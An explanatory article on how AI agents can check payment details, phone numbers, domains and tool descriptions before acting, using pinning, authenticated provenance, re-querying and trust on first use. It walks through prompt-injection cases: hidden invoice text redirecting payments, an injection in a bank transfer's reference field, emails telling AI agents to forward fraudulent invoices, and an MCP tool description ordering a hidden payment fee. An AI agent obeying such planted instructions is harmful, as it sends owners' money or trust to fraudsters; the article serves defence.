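# How AI agents should verify payment details, phone numbers and domains before acting on them

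## What is a sensitive identifier, and what can an agent do before acting on one?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks on someone's behalf, such as paying bills, placing calls or logging in to websites, often without a person approving each step. Many of these tasks depend on a *sensitive identifier*, a short string that determines who receives money, data or trust when the agent acts on it. Examples include account numbers, phone numbers, domain names and cryptocurrency wallet addresses. The agent needs a way to decide whether the string is the right one. Most of the available methods are older than AI agents, because people were already sending payments to the wrong accounts.

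Suppose a small firm lets an agent pay routine invoices below £1,000. An invoice for £640 arrives by email from a supplier the firm has paid every month for two years. The order number is right and the amount is about what the firm expected. The invoice has a notice near the bottom that the supplier has moved to a new bank, with a new sort code and account number. Should the agent pay the new account?

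The case is hypothetical. It adapts one from RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank. (Abbasova's own concern is who should bear the loss, which UK payment rules leave unclear.)

The notice could mean that the supplier has changed banks, or that someone has got into the supplier's mailbox, copied a genuine invoice and swapped the account number. A competent fraudster can make the text the agent sees identical in both cases, so the agent can't tell which happened by careful reading alone.

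### How an agent comes to act on the wrong string

An agent is built around a language model, which takes in text called the context (the owner's instructions, the email, the invoice, the results of earlier steps) and produces more text. Some of that output is a *tool call*, a structured request such as "pay this amount to this account", which software outside the model carries out.

The owner's instructions and the stranger's email both reach the model as text, which makes *prompt injection* possible. In this attack, someone places text in material the agent reads so that the agent does something its user did not intend. In RUSI's version of the case, the invoice contains a hidden instruction from the fraudster to use new bank details, and the agent follows it without the owner clicking on or approving anything. Even an agent that no hidden text could fool would still have to decide what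 to do about the visible notice.

### The same fraud against people

Criminals have used this trick on human staff for years. In the United States it is usually called business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 24,768 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. Losses were $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint, up from a total of $2.77 billion in 2024. These figures cover more than the invoice case, because the category includes unauthorised transfers that criminals bring about by compromising phone numbers and virtual meetings as well as email.

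British figures come closer. The National Crime Agency, citing the police reporting service, puts losses to invoice fraud at £3,908,086 in September 2025, from 83 reports. Some of those reports will involve fake invoices with no real supplier behind them. The best annual series for the narrower fraud, in which a criminal redirects a payment meant for a genuine payee, comes from UK Finance, the banks' trade body. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts 2,305 cases and £41.3 million lost in 2025, of which £28.0 million came from business accounts. Losses have been falling, from £68.8 million in 2020.

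These totals include only reported cases in which money was lost. Surveys suggest that businesses encounter the fraud far more often. According to the UK's statistics office, the ONS, the Home Office's Economic Crime Survey 2024 found that 7% of businesses with employees had experienced mandate fraud (fraud using changed bank details) in the previous year. The survey found that "over a quarter" had experienced fraud of any kind, which the National Crime Agency's National Assessment Centre (2026) equates to 389,000 businesses, so 7% would be roughly 100,000. By comparison, UK Finance's members recorded 1,307 business cases with a loss in 2024.

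Some of that gap must be unreported losses. But the National Assessment Centre says the survey counts attempts, and if most of the gap is failed attempts, the clerks whom agents are replacing already refuse the great majority of false changes. An agent has to do at least that well to be an improvement.

The average loss is also far above £1,000, at about £23,000 per business case in UK Finance's 2025 data. Small invoices aren't necessarily safe, though. People are probably least likely to report small losses, and a false account number, once accepted, can be used to pay the next invoice too. UK Finance counted 2,092 fraudulent payments across 1,217 business cases.

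### What account numbers, phone numbers, domains and wallet addresses share

None of these strings shows who owns it. Eight-digit account numbers, phone numbers and wallet addresses (the strings that identify where a cryptocurrency network should credit a payment) don't contain their owners' names. Domains may be riskier because they contain words, which can lead people to trust them without evidence of who owns them. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* includes co-pany.com and company-usa.com as examples of spoofed email domains that imitate company.com.

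In a more recent case described by RUSI, the British shoe brand Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026 and its new owner took down the standalone website. Fraudsters put up copycat sites to catch customers who were still searching for it. By June, ChatGPT was including some of those sites in its answers to shopping queries, according to the scam-checking service Ask Silver.

A tiny change to a sensitive identifier also redirects the whole action. Small errors in most other data do little damage. A letter probably still arrives if the supplier's street is misspelled, but a call to a phone number with one wrong digit reaches a stranger. Deliberate substitution is worse than a slip because the attacker chooses who the agent reaches.

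An action taken on a wrong identifier is often hard to undo. In 2025, the FBI's recovery team tried to freeze stolen money in 3,900 incidents involving several kinds of fraud, and froze 58% of it. That rate covers only the incidents the team took up, so we can't infer much from it about victims who noticed late. In Britain, victims of invoice and mandate scams got back 48% of their losses in 2025, and business victims only 38%. The EU's banking authority and the European Central Bank reported that users across the European Economic Area bore about 85% of fraud losses on credit transfers in 2024 (EBA, 2025). Cryptocurrency payments generally involve no bank that could recall them, and no one can take back a password typed into the wrong login page.

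### Three questions about one string

Checking an account number involves at least three separate tasks, and a method that does one of them well may be useless for the others.

An agent can use arithmetic to check whether a value is well formed. For example, an international bank account number (IBAN) includes two check digits. Software moves the first four characters to the end, turns the letters into numbers and divides the result by 97. A valid IBAN leaves a remainder of 1, and any single mistyped digit makes the check fail. This is a good way to catch accidental errors, including those a model makes when copying a long number, but it doesn't protect against fraud because a fraudster's real bank account also has a valid IBAN.

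*Does the value belong to the intended party?* An agent has to ask the bank, the phone company, the domain registrar or the supplier, because this can't be calculated from the string.

Two incidents in the FBI report show that an account number may not reveal what others already know about the account. In March 2025 a home buyer in Missouri received wire instructions for over $1.3 million from what looked like the title company, and the FBI had the receiving account frozen. In April a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account. The city could not have detected the problem from the account number, but the receiving bank recognised the account because of the earlier freeze and queried the wire with the city's bank, which was then able to issue a recall. The account's owner was also a scam victim, whom fraudsters had instructed to pass $1 million on to Hong Kong.

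*Does it still belong to them?* A sound check from two years ago shows only who held the account then. In the invoice case, the firm has made 24 successful payments to the old account number. Those payments are strong evidence of who held the account when they were made, but they don't show whether the supplier closed it last week.

### The vocabulary

A *binding* is the claim that a particular identifier belongs to a particular person or organisation. In the invoice, the binding is that the new account belongs to the supplier. Anyone can assert a binding, so the agent needs reasons beyond the assertion to believe it, and those reasons must ultimately rest on something the firm trusts from the start. This is called a *trust anchor*, and it may be a key, a record or an authority. For the invoice, it might be the paper contract that the owner signed at the supplier's office, which includes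 the supplier's phone number.

A *pin* is a stored value that later values must match before the agent proceeds. If the firm has pinned the old account number, the number on the new invoice doesn't match and the agent stops. A pin is only as reliable as the way the firm got it. If the firm stored the account number from the supplier's first invoice without checking it, the firm used *trust on first use*, which means accepting the first value seen and objecting if a later one differs. A *verified record* includes the account number, how and when the firm verified it, and who may change it.

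*Provenance* is the record of where a value came from and who passed it on. The new account number came from a PDF attached to an email sent from an address at the supplier's domain. Provenance is *authenticated* when the agent can check it cryptographically or with a responsible authority, for instance by testing a digital signature on the invoice against a key it already holds for the supplier.

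*Re-querying* means looking up a value again when the agent acts, instead of using the stored one. For example, the agent might log in to the supplier's customer portal on the day of payment and read the account number there.

An *out-of-band check* confirms a value over a channel that was not supplied in the message proposing it and that the sender does not control. Ringing the number in the signed contract qualifies, but ringing the number on the suspicious invoice does not, because the fraudster may well answer. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* guidance advises people to look up the company's number themselves. A second channel does not help if the attacker chose it. In a case that the National Assessment Centre dates to February 2024, a finance worker transferred £20 million after a virtual meeting with deepfaked colleagues.

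The remaining two terms describe how a binding can change over time. *Rotation* is when the same owner legitimately changes the value, such as when a supplier moves to a new bank. *Reassignment* is when the same value passes to a different owner. For example, if the supplier gives up its landline and the phone company later issues the number to someone else, an agent that calls the number in the contract will reach a stranger.

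A pin raises a false alarm after a rotation, but it fails to detect the real problem after a reassignment because the value still matches.

### The three options

When the agent receives the new account number, it can keep the one it already has, demand proof of where the new one came from, or ask again.

| Option | What the agent does with the invoice | Characteristic error |
|---|---|---|
| Pin | Refuses any account other than the stored one | The stored value is out of date, or was wrong when the firm first stored it |
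| Require authenticated provenance | Accepts the new account only with checkable evidence that the supplier issued it | The evidence is genuine but the value is false, because an attacker controls the supplier's mailbox or key |
| Re-query | Looks up or asks for the supplier's current account before paying | The answer is fresh but false, because an attacker controls the source or supplied the contact details |

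Pinning requires the fewest resources of these checks and is the hardest to defeat by persuasion, because software outside the model compares the two numbers and a convincing invoice can't affect the result. But pinning can't distinguish a legitimate change of details from an attack, so someone has to handle the alert each time.

The main advantage of authenticated provenance is that it can let an agent accept a legitimate change of details without a phone call. But it only establishes who sent the new details, which may not be enough to stop invoice fraud. UK Finance notes that this fraud often involves intercepted emails or a compromised email account. If the fraudster writes from the supplier's real mailbox, the email passes a check that it came from the supplier's domain, and the money still goes to the fraudster. A small supplier may also send nothing that an agent could authenticate.

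Re-querying deals with staleness directly, but its reliability depends on the source. Calling the number in the contract is a strong check. Searching the web for the supplier's bank details may be weaker than using the pinned value, because it replaces details that someone once verified with an unverified search result.

An agent can combine these options, and in practice it probably should. It can pin the old account, treat the mismatch as a reason to re-query, and accept the new number only from a source that the invoice did not supply. Paying a false invoice is also much worse than holding a genuine one, because the firm may never recover the money and still owes the supplier. If the agent wrongly holds a genuine invoice, the supplier waits a few days for £640 and someone makes a phone call.

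What an agent may do also depends on its owner's instructions. RUSI distinguishes between authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details and wider discretion to choose recipients. An agent with only the narrower authority can't pay the new account based on the invoice alone, however convincing it is. It has to hold the payment until someone verifies the change.

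## How do wrong account numbers, phone numbers and domains reach an agent?

In the invoice case, the doubtful account number came in an email from outside the firm. Even when nobody sends the agent a wrong value, the model may make one up, or a web search may return one that a fraudster planted. The distinction matters because a check that works for one route can fail for another. For example, a web search will often correct an invented phone number, but it is also how a planted number reaches the agent.

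### Values the model makes up

A language model writes by predicting which text is likely to come next. If a user asks for the login page of a small bank whose web address was rare in the training data, the model can still produce an address. It will probably look plausible, with the bank's name in it and perhaps the word "login", but it is a guess and may be wrong when an agent opens it.

*Large Language Models (LLMs) Are Falling for Phishing Scams* gives some idea of how often language models give the wrong domain. In 2025 Netcraft, which sells services that detect and remove phishing sites, asked models from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family where to log in to 50 brands. The prompts were ordinary, such as a user saying they had lost a bookmark. The answers contained 97 different domains. The right brand owned 64 of them and unrelated businesses owned 5. The other 28 were unregistered, parked (registered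 but unused) or empty.

Netcraft's count of distinct domains doesn't support its conclusion that more than one in three users could land on a site the brand doesn't own. If a model gives the right domain 99 times and a wrong one once, this method counts one right and one wrong. The share of users who would get a wrong domain is probably well below a third, though the counts don't allow a better estimate. Results were worse for regional banks and credit unions than for global brands, which is a concern for an agent that deals with small suppliers.

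An agent that tries to open an unregistered domain gets an error. But anyone can register the name in minutes for little money, and the same wrong answer then leads to whatever page the new owner puts there. An attacker can find out which wrong names models tend to produce by asking them the questions a user would ask, and never has to contact the victim.

Exploiting a model's mistakes is worthwhile for an attacker only if models repeat them. The best evidence that they do comes from software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers and coding agents install by name from a public registry. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked whether the packages in them existed. At least 5.2% of the packages from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open-source models did not exist, for a total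 of 205,474 different invented names. According to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Code Creates Major Security Risk Through 'Package Hallucinations'* (2025), 43% of the invented names recurred across multiple queries. An attacker who publishes malicious code under one of those names can expect some installations.

An invented name can also spread once it is written down. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, describes a package called "react-codeshift" that did not exist, but whose name appeared in 237 code repositories by January 2026. It spread through AI-generated "skills", files of instructions that agents load before a task. An agent that reads such a file copies the invented name from it.

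The largest measurement for domains is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. The researchers gave two models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million different web addresses. About 37% of the addresses did not work, and threat databases already listed another 13,229 (0.6%) as malicious.

The 37% is much too high as an estimate for everyday use. The researchers wrote the prompts to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as a tendency to accept that whatever the user mentions exists. Both models were small, cheap versions from the spring and early summer of 2025, and stronger models with a search tool probably do better. And about half of the dead addresses were wrong pages on a real, registered domain, which no outsider can buy. Only 10.8% of them, or about 87,600 addresses, had a wholly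 invented domain. (Unit 42 also reports about 250,000 domains that an attacker could register. It's hard to see how 87,600 addresses could contain that many, so the larger number is best left alone.)

Criminals later used domains that the models had invented. On 8 March 2026 both models produced addresses on a domain that resembled the shopping site of a national postal service. On 31 March someone registered that domain and put up a copy of the real site. The copy collected card details and took bank transfers, and its operator could change the IBAN on the page by sending a command through a messaging app. An agent that followed the invented address would therefore have picked up a false account number as well. In another case, a fake postal app appeared 51 days after the models had first produced its domain.

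Unit 42 thinks the criminals in effect got these names from a language model, and points to files showing that the first attacker wrote the site with an AI coding assistant. That is weak evidence that a model also supplied the name. Fraudsters chose plausible lookalike domains long before chatbots existed, and a watchlist of tens of thousands of plausible names will include some of them by coincidence. In one of Unit 42's own cases, the attacker registered a false domain for a bank in the United Arab Emirates 11 months before the researchers' models produced the name. Models' tendency to invent domains is well measured, and criminals have registered some of the same names, but the research doesn't identify a victim whom an AI system sent to one of these sites.

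Pinning, or storing a verified value for reuse, removes the problem for parties the agent already deals with. An agent that logs in to the same bank every week should take the address from its verified record, never from the model. A new party has no pinned value, but requiring a source works unusually well here because a newly invented value has none. Software outside the model can refuse any domain or number that does not appear, character for character, in a document the agent has retrieved. The software has to do the matching because a model can invent a source too. A match shows only that the value came from somewhere, so an invented name can still pass once it has been copied into other documents. The name "react-codeshift", for example, spread to 237 repositories.

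Asking the same model again is almost useless as a check. Both models Unit 42 tested produced the false postal domain at every randomness setting. Checking that the domain exists helps only until someone registers it, after which the check makes the false domain look legitimate. A newly registered domain also has no bad history, so lists of known malicious sites won't include it.

### Sources that someone has poisoned

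An agent that searches the web needs to guess less, but it depends on what the search finds. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* tested this for customer service lines, with 178 prompts across seven AI models. The models gave a number for 91% of the prompts, and 64% matched the one on the brand's own page.

The 36% in the title of the study by Seer, a marketing agency, probably includes prompts that got no number at all. Seer reports 68% accuracy for the least accurate model it tested, so the average across models can't be 64% if both figures are measured the same way. If so, the share of prompts that got a wrong number would be closer to 27%. Some of those numbers will have been old or departmental lines rather than scams. The more useful finding is that 59% of the sources the models cited were sites the brand doesn't control, such as third-party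 directories of support numbers.

In December 2025 Aurascape, an AI security company, reported that attackers were planting false airline support numbers across the web so that AI systems would repeat them. They put the numbers on hacked government and university sites, on WordPress blogs, in YouTube descriptions and in Yelp reviews. Frank on Fraud's *AI Search Poisoning* reports that when the researchers asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the reservations number of the airline Emirates, it returned the number of a scam call centre. Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, gave false numbers with booking instructions and cited ten sources, all of which attackers had hacked or manipulated.

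The campaign Aurascape found was probably not the first of its kind in the wild, although Aurascape believed it was. ZeroFox (2025), a threat intelligence company, had described much the same method in August. In the campaign ZeroFox described, the attackers wrote pages in the form of questions a customer might ask, uploaded them as PDFs to government and university sites, and posted matching text on forums and on the quotations pages of Goodreads, a book review site. The repetition is deliberate, and it will fool a system that trusts a number more when it appears on several sites, even though a single group wrote all the copies.

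At least one person lost money this way. Frank on Fraud reports that in August 2025 a man called a number Google's AI had given him for the cruise line Royal Caribbean, and fraudulent charges then appeared on his card. Google has responded to incidents like this by saying that its protections are highly effective. That may be true of most searches, and a single case can't refute it. But an agent that places thousands of calls will be given some fraudulent numbers, and it won't be able to identify them from the AI's answer alone.

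The same thing happens with domains. When Netcraft asked Perplexity for the login page of the American bank Wells Fargo, the top link was a copy of the bank's site on Google Sites, a free service for building web pages. The domain belonged to Google and was old, famous and on no list of malicious sites, so it would have passed a reputation check. An agent would have to compare it with the bank's real domain to catch the problem.

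Attackers can use code to divert payments to the wrong wallet address. In another campaign that Netcraft found, someone built a fake programming interface for Solana, a blockchain, that sent users' transactions to the attacker's wallet. The attacker promoted it with tutorials, forum answers and dozens of code repositories under invented identities, apparently so that AI coding assistants would suggest it. At least five developers copied the code into public projects, some of which showed signs of AI tool use. It is unclear how much money was lost.

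ChatGPT has also linked to copycat sites of Russell & Bromley, the shoe brand whose own website closed in early 2026. Retail Gazette's *Scam warning as fake retailer websites appearing in ChatGPT search results* reports that when the Ask Silver service asked ChatGPT for popular Russell & Bromley purses and bags, the reply included products, prices and links to sources, and some of the links led to fraudulent shops. Scammers also copied the site of Dunelm, a homeware chain that is still trading, so a brand's own website doesn't have to be closed for this to happen. National Trading Standards' *‘Poisoned’ AI models recommending scam websites to consumers* reports that AI recommendations sent hundreds of visitors a day to the scam sites, which took payment for goods that never arrived. This was a real campaign and almost certainly had victims, though the warning counts visitors and not losses.

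ChatGPT probably found the shops through live search. Its replies included links, and according to TechSpot, a ChatGPT spokesperson said the company had removed the sites from its search index. That would not help if the model had learned about the shops in training. National Trading Standards, a British consumer protection body, instead attributes the episode to poisoned training data, and cites research on how few malicious documents it takes to corrupt a model. The difference matters to anyone running an agent, because a newer or better trained model would not fix a problem in the search results.

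Re-querying fails here because in most of these cases the system had already run a fresh query and got an answer that was up to date but false. Using a second search tool may not help either, because the Emirates numbers appeared in both Perplexity and Google.

Checking against a saved phone number or domain would have worked for anyone who had one. Airline customers often have the right number in a booking confirmation. A Russell & Bromley customer who used the old web address would have reached a dead page, which is the correct result for a shop that has closed its site. The agent has to compare the whole domain, because a fake one can begin with a real one. Gizmodo gives the example of canon.com-ijsetup.com, a phishing site whose address starts with the printer company's real domain.

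An agent that checks where a detail came from also has to check that the source has authority over it. The planted PDFs really were on university websites, and a cryptographic check of the connection would have confirmed that, but a university has no authority over an airline's phone number. The agent needs a page that the airline controls, and it has to know the airline's domain from somewhere other than the search that produced the number.

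### Values in the material the agent has to read

Wrong details can arrive in the emails, documents or records that the owner gives the agent to work through, since some of them contain text written by strangers. The invoice with new bank details arrived this way. The attacker only has to get text into this material, without waiting for a model to guess wrong or for a search to find a planted page.

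An attacker can get text into an agent's context by sending a very small payment. In 2026 Blue41, a company that monitors the behaviour of AI agents, tested the assistant in an unnamed European bank's app. Customers could ask the assistant about their accounts. The testers sent a cent or two (the company gives both figures) to the target account and wrote a prompt injection in the payment reference field. The injection had no effect until the customer asked for a list of recent transactions. The software then placed the records, including the injection, in the model's context, and the assistant showed the customer a false request to log in again.

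Unlike an ordinary phishing email, which has to imitate the bank, this message appeared inside the bank's real app and could mention the customer's real transactions. The bank had filters against prompt injection, but the text resembled ordinary payment data closely enough to get past them. The attack was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 and the bank have since confirmed that their fixes work.

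One of the remedies they discussed was a limit on the links the assistant may show, and a pin could do this job. A bank knows its own domains, so software can block every other link, whatever the model writes. Provenance helps too, since the bank's systems already record that the payer wrote the reference text and the bank did not. (Attackers can also forge the data fields around a value, plant a false value in an agent's memory, or slip a lookalike wallet address into a payment history.)

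Real-world attempts followed a similar pattern. In July, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer agents into making cryptocurrency payments. In October, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Barracuda, another security company, had found phishing emails that targeted people and AI assistants at once.

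The closest match to the invoice case is an email campaign from 22 October 2026. Sublime, a company that screens email for attacks, published its report on the campaign four days later (listed under latest research in Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools*). Trent (2026) summarises the findings in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*. The emails went mostly to financial controllers, who oversee a company's accounts. Each posed as a message from the company's own chief executive or co-founder and carried an invoice for about $88,000 in the name of a real cybersecurity firm. The emails also included a fabricated chain of earlier replies and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

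All of that was meant for the human reader, but the emails also contained text that no mail program would display, instructing any AI agent reading the message to forward it, with the invoice, to an accounts payable address at the same company. The instructions did not include making a payment. The attacker seems to have hoped that the invoice would be more likely to be paid if it came from a colleague.

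When Sublime Security tried the emails on several models, some left the hidden text out of their summaries, some repeated it, and some recognised the attack and advised the user to report it. No loss is on record. The campaign may also be unusual, at least for now. Two of the company's staff, Scholten and Filar, wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* (June 2026) that almost all the prompt injections they were seeing in the wild tried to get a malicious email past an AI security filter. Those attacks don't require an agent that can forward or pay anything.

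Forwarding a fraudulent email hides where it came from. The original came from outside the company, and checking its sender could have exposed it. Once the controller's agent has forwarded it, the payments team receives it from a colleague's real mailbox, so a check on the latest sender will pass. A useful check has to go back to whoever first supplied the account number.

Checking the invoice against a pinned account, meaning one the company has already verified, is more reliable. If the company has no verified account for the cybersecurity firm, or has a different one from the one on the invoice, the payment stops, even if a colleague forwarded the invoice. Asking for the details again also works, as long as the request goes through a separate channel from the one the invoice came through.

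Attackers don't need hidden text to request a fraudulent payment. Microsoft (2026) describes a campaign of more than a million emails whose senders posed as chief executives and asked accounts departments, in visible text, for nearly $50,000 each. The emails included a forged email thread and a fake invoice in the name of the software company ServiceNow.

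## What does trusting the first value seen protect against?

Trust on first use (TOFU) protects against a false value that appears after the agent has stored a genuine one, but not against a false first value. Much of the practical experience with it comes from SSH (Secure Shell), a protocol for logging in to other computers over a network.

An SSH server identifies itself with a *host key*, a cryptographic key that no other machine should be able to use. This matters because someone who controls part of the network can intercept a connection, present a key of their own and collect the user's password. The client (the user's software) can detect the interception only if it already knows the real server's key. Ylonen and Lonvick (2006), in *The Secure Shell (SSH) Protocol Architecture*, the standard that sets out the design, suggest that a client can build its own list of keys as it goes:

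1. The client looks up the server's name in its list.
2. If the name isn't there, the client accepts whatever key the server presents and saves it.
3. If the name is there, the client compares the presented key with the saved one.
4. If the keys match, the client connects. If they differ, it stops and warns the user.

The client can't recognise an impostor at step 2, so Red Hat's *Event Sequence of an SSH Connection* advises users to contact the server's administrator before connecting for the first time. Ylonen and Lonvick wrote that software should not normally accept unchecked keys by default, but they kept the option because no general system for certifying host keys existed, and people who found SSH too awkward would have continued using older and much less secure protocols such as telnet.

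An attacker who intercepts only the first connection will probably be discovered. The second connection reaches the real server, whose key doesn't match the false one on the client's list, so the client stops. To stay hidden, the attacker has to intercept every later connection too.

OpenSSH, a common version of the software, lets users choose how strictly to apply the procedure. According to OpenBSD's *ssh_config.5*, the default setting asks a person to confirm each new key and refuses changed ones. The "accept-new" setting saves new keys without asking but still refuses changed ones, so it suits a program running unattended. With "yes", the client refuses any server that isn't already on the list. With "no", it accepts new keys and, with some restrictions, changed ones too. An agent that pays whatever account number is on the latest invoice is like a client set to "no", because it accepts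 changed details without checking them.

### The same procedure for a supplier's bank account

For invoices, the steps are almost the same:

1. The payment software finds the supplier's entry in the firm's own records, starting from the order number on the invoice.
2. If the entry has no bank account, the software stores the one on the invoice and pays it.
3. If the entry has an account, the software compares the two sort codes and account numbers digit by digit.
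4. If they match, it pays. If they differ, it holds the payment and alerts a person.

In the invoice case, the software would hold the £640 payment because the new account doesn't match the one the firm stored for the supplier two years ago. A fraudster who broke into the supplier's mailbox last week was too late to supply that first value.

Suppose the firm pays the supplier every month for five years, and each of the 60 invoices independently has a 0.1% chance (an invented figure) of carrying a substituted account. An agent that always pays the account on the latest invoice will pay a fraudster at least once with probability 1 − 0.999^60, or about 5.8%. Under TOFU, this happens only if the first invoice carries a substituted account, so the probability is 0.1%.

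That comparison makes TOFU look better than it is, because a wrong first value can misdirect every later payment as well. The agent that follows each invoice misdirects 60 × 0.001 = 0.06 payments on average. The TOFU agent has a 0.001 chance of misdirecting all 60, which is also 0.06 on average. At £640 a payment, the expected loss is £38.40 either way, but under TOFU it comes from a one in a thousand chance of losing £38,400.

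If the supplier complains after two missed payments and the firm then corrects the account, the expected number of missed payments under TOFU falls to 0.001 × 2 = 0.002.

| How the agent chooses the account | Chance of at least one misdirected payment | Expected misdirected payments out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the latest invoice | 5.8% | 0.06 |
| Keeps the first value, and nobody notices an error | 0.1% | 0.06 |
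| Keeps the first value, and the supplier complains after two missed payments | 0.1% | 0.002 |

A false first account could go unnoticed for 60 payments if the fraudster kept altering the invoices, or if the agent paid the stored account without reading the one on the invoice. Otherwise, the second invoice would carry the supplier's real account, and the agent would detect the mismatch when the firm had lost only one payment. But the mismatch wouldn't establish which account was genuine. The real one would look like an attempted fraud, because it would be an unfamiliar account on an otherwise ordinary invoice, so a careful clerk might well reject it and keep paying the criminal.

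Most of TOFU's benefit depends on detecting a bad first value. Detection matters even more when the first value is more likely to be false than later ones. Suppose the first account has a 1% chance of being false, each later invoice has a 0.1% chance, and nobody notices an error. Over 60 payments, TOFU misdirects an average of 60 × 0.01 = 0.6, almost nine times as many as following each invoice, which misdirects 0.01 + 59 × 0.001 = 0.069.

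A wrong first value is a realistic worry for phone numbers, which AI models often got wrong in Seer Interactive's tests. An agent that saved a wrong number from its first search would keep calling it. For the supplier's account, checking the first value through a separate channel takes one phone call and protects all 60 payments.

### What people did when a key changed

These figures also assume that whoever receives an alarm handles it correctly. If the firm's staff approved half of the false account changes that TOFU flagged, the chance of at least one misdirected payment would rise to about 3.0%. If they approved all of them, it would be 5.8%, the same as without TOFU.

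The best-known evidence suggests that users rarely verify a server's key when it changes. *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (Gutmann, 2011) describes a plan to test whether users would notice a false key that resembled the real one. Gutmann approached two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, some of them highly skilled. For a baseline, he asked the support staff how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it had changed over the past several years. The staff couldn't recall anyone doing so and found no record of it. Gutmann dropped the experiment because users who never checked completely different keys could hardly do worse with similar ones.

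This informal enquiry relied on the memories and records of support staff, and some users may have asked a colleague instead of contacting support. There is also no sign that any of the changed keys came from an attacker, so ignoring the warnings may have done no harm in those two organisations. But *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (Ylonen, 2019) reports the same behaviour from work with dozens of large enterprises, and Ylonen, who designed SSH, had little reason to exaggerate its failings.

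Ylonen's explanation is largely about scale. A company with 100,000 servers can easily reinstall 2,000 of them a day, usually with new keys. Nearly every key-change warning is then a false alarm, so people learn to dismiss the warnings. Ylonen thinks TOFU works well in small, static environments with technically skilled users. A firm with 40 suppliers who seldom change banks is much closer to that than to a large data centre, and could check every mismatch by phone.

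Gutmann also describes two ways to fool users who pay some attention. One exploits the *fingerprint*, a string of hexadecimal digits that the client computes from a key so that a person can compare it with a known value. An attacker generates many keys and keeps one whose fingerprint resembles the real server's. In Gutmann's example, the two fingerprints share their first six digits and their last two, so someone who checks only the ends will accept the false key.

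Wallet addresses have much the same weakness, because anyone can generate them in bulk and keep one that looks right. A lookalike domain is even easier to get, since the attacker can choose the spelling. Bank account numbers are probably safer because the bank normally assigns them, so a fraudster would need a lot of luck to get one that differs from the supplier's by one digit.

The other attack makes the client show a mild warning instead of a serious one. Older SSH servers could support two versions of the protocol, with separate keys and fingerprints. An attack tool called ssharpd intercepts the connection and offers the version the user hasn't used before. The client has no saved key for that version, so it reports a new key instead of a changed one, and many users accept new keys without checking them.

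A fraudster can get around a firm's stored payment records by presenting an existing supplier as a new one. If the firm knows the supplier as "Harbour Print Ltd" and the invoice comes from "Harbour Print Services", a clerk may create a second entry. That entry has no stored account number, so the fraudster's number is saved as the first value and triggers no alarm.

### What changes when software does the comparing

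Software largely solves the near-match problem. When code outside the language model compares two account numbers digit by digit, a single wrong digit makes the check fail, no matter how many invoices the code has already processed.

The software should remove spaces from an IBAN before making an exact comparison, because people write the same IBAN with and without them. It should not treat lookalike letters in a domain as equal, because then it would accept the substitution it is meant to catch.

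Software is no better than a clerk at spotting an old supplier under a new name, and may be worse. A clerk might remember Harbour Print, but a program that searches for an exact name finds no entry. The procedure above therefore starts from the order number. A fraudster who copies a genuine invoice also copies its order number, so the software can use it to find the real supplier's entry and see that the accounts don't match. If an invoice has no order number that the firm recognises, the software should treat the payee as new and ask for an out-of-band check before storing anything.

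Someone also has to decide what to do about a mismatch. When a host key changes, Red Hat's instructions leave it to the user to remove the saved key before connecting again. An agent that can edit the list could delete the key itself, and a convincing email might be enough to make it do so. If the agent instead refers every mismatch to a person, the firm again relies on people like those in Gutmann's two organisations.

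### Pinning the descriptions of an agent's tools

Developers already use TOFU to protect agents from changes in the tools they call. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. The tools, which might send an email or make a payment, come from a program called an MCP server, which gives each one a name, a description and a list of inputs. The model reads the descriptions to decide which tool to call, so an attacker can put a prompt injection in a description.

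*MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, describes a tool that supposedly returns an inspirational quote each day. Its description contains an instruction for the model to add a hidden 0.5% fee to every outgoing payment and send the money to another account. The model doesn't have to call the tool for this to work, because the description is already in its context. A user might have approved the tool when the description was harmless. Security researchers call a malicious change after approval a *rug pull*.

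MCP doesn't prevent this. A server can notify the client that its tools have changed, but according to *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (2026), the notification only prompts the client to fetch the tool list again, and the protocol doesn't require the client to ask the user for new approval.

MCP servers often change while keeping the same identifiers. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) examined the public MCP registry and found 8,900 servers with more than one published version. Of these, about 40.6% had rewritten their description or changed where they pointed under the same identifiers, and 370 (4.2%) had moved to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of those moves were routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry keeps no history of individual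 tools' descriptions, so the study couldn't measure how often those change.

A pin can at least detect the change. Invariant Labs' *MCP-Scan* does this by storing a *hash* of a tool's definition and comparing it with a new one later. A hash is a short value computed from a longer text, and in practice it changes if the text does. Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduces mcp-context-protector, a program that sits between the agent and the MCP server. It blocks a new server completely until a person has reviewed its instructions and tool descriptions. If a tool's description or inputs later change, it blocks that tool, and if the server's general instructions change, it blocks the whole server. The model sees the new text only if someone approves it.

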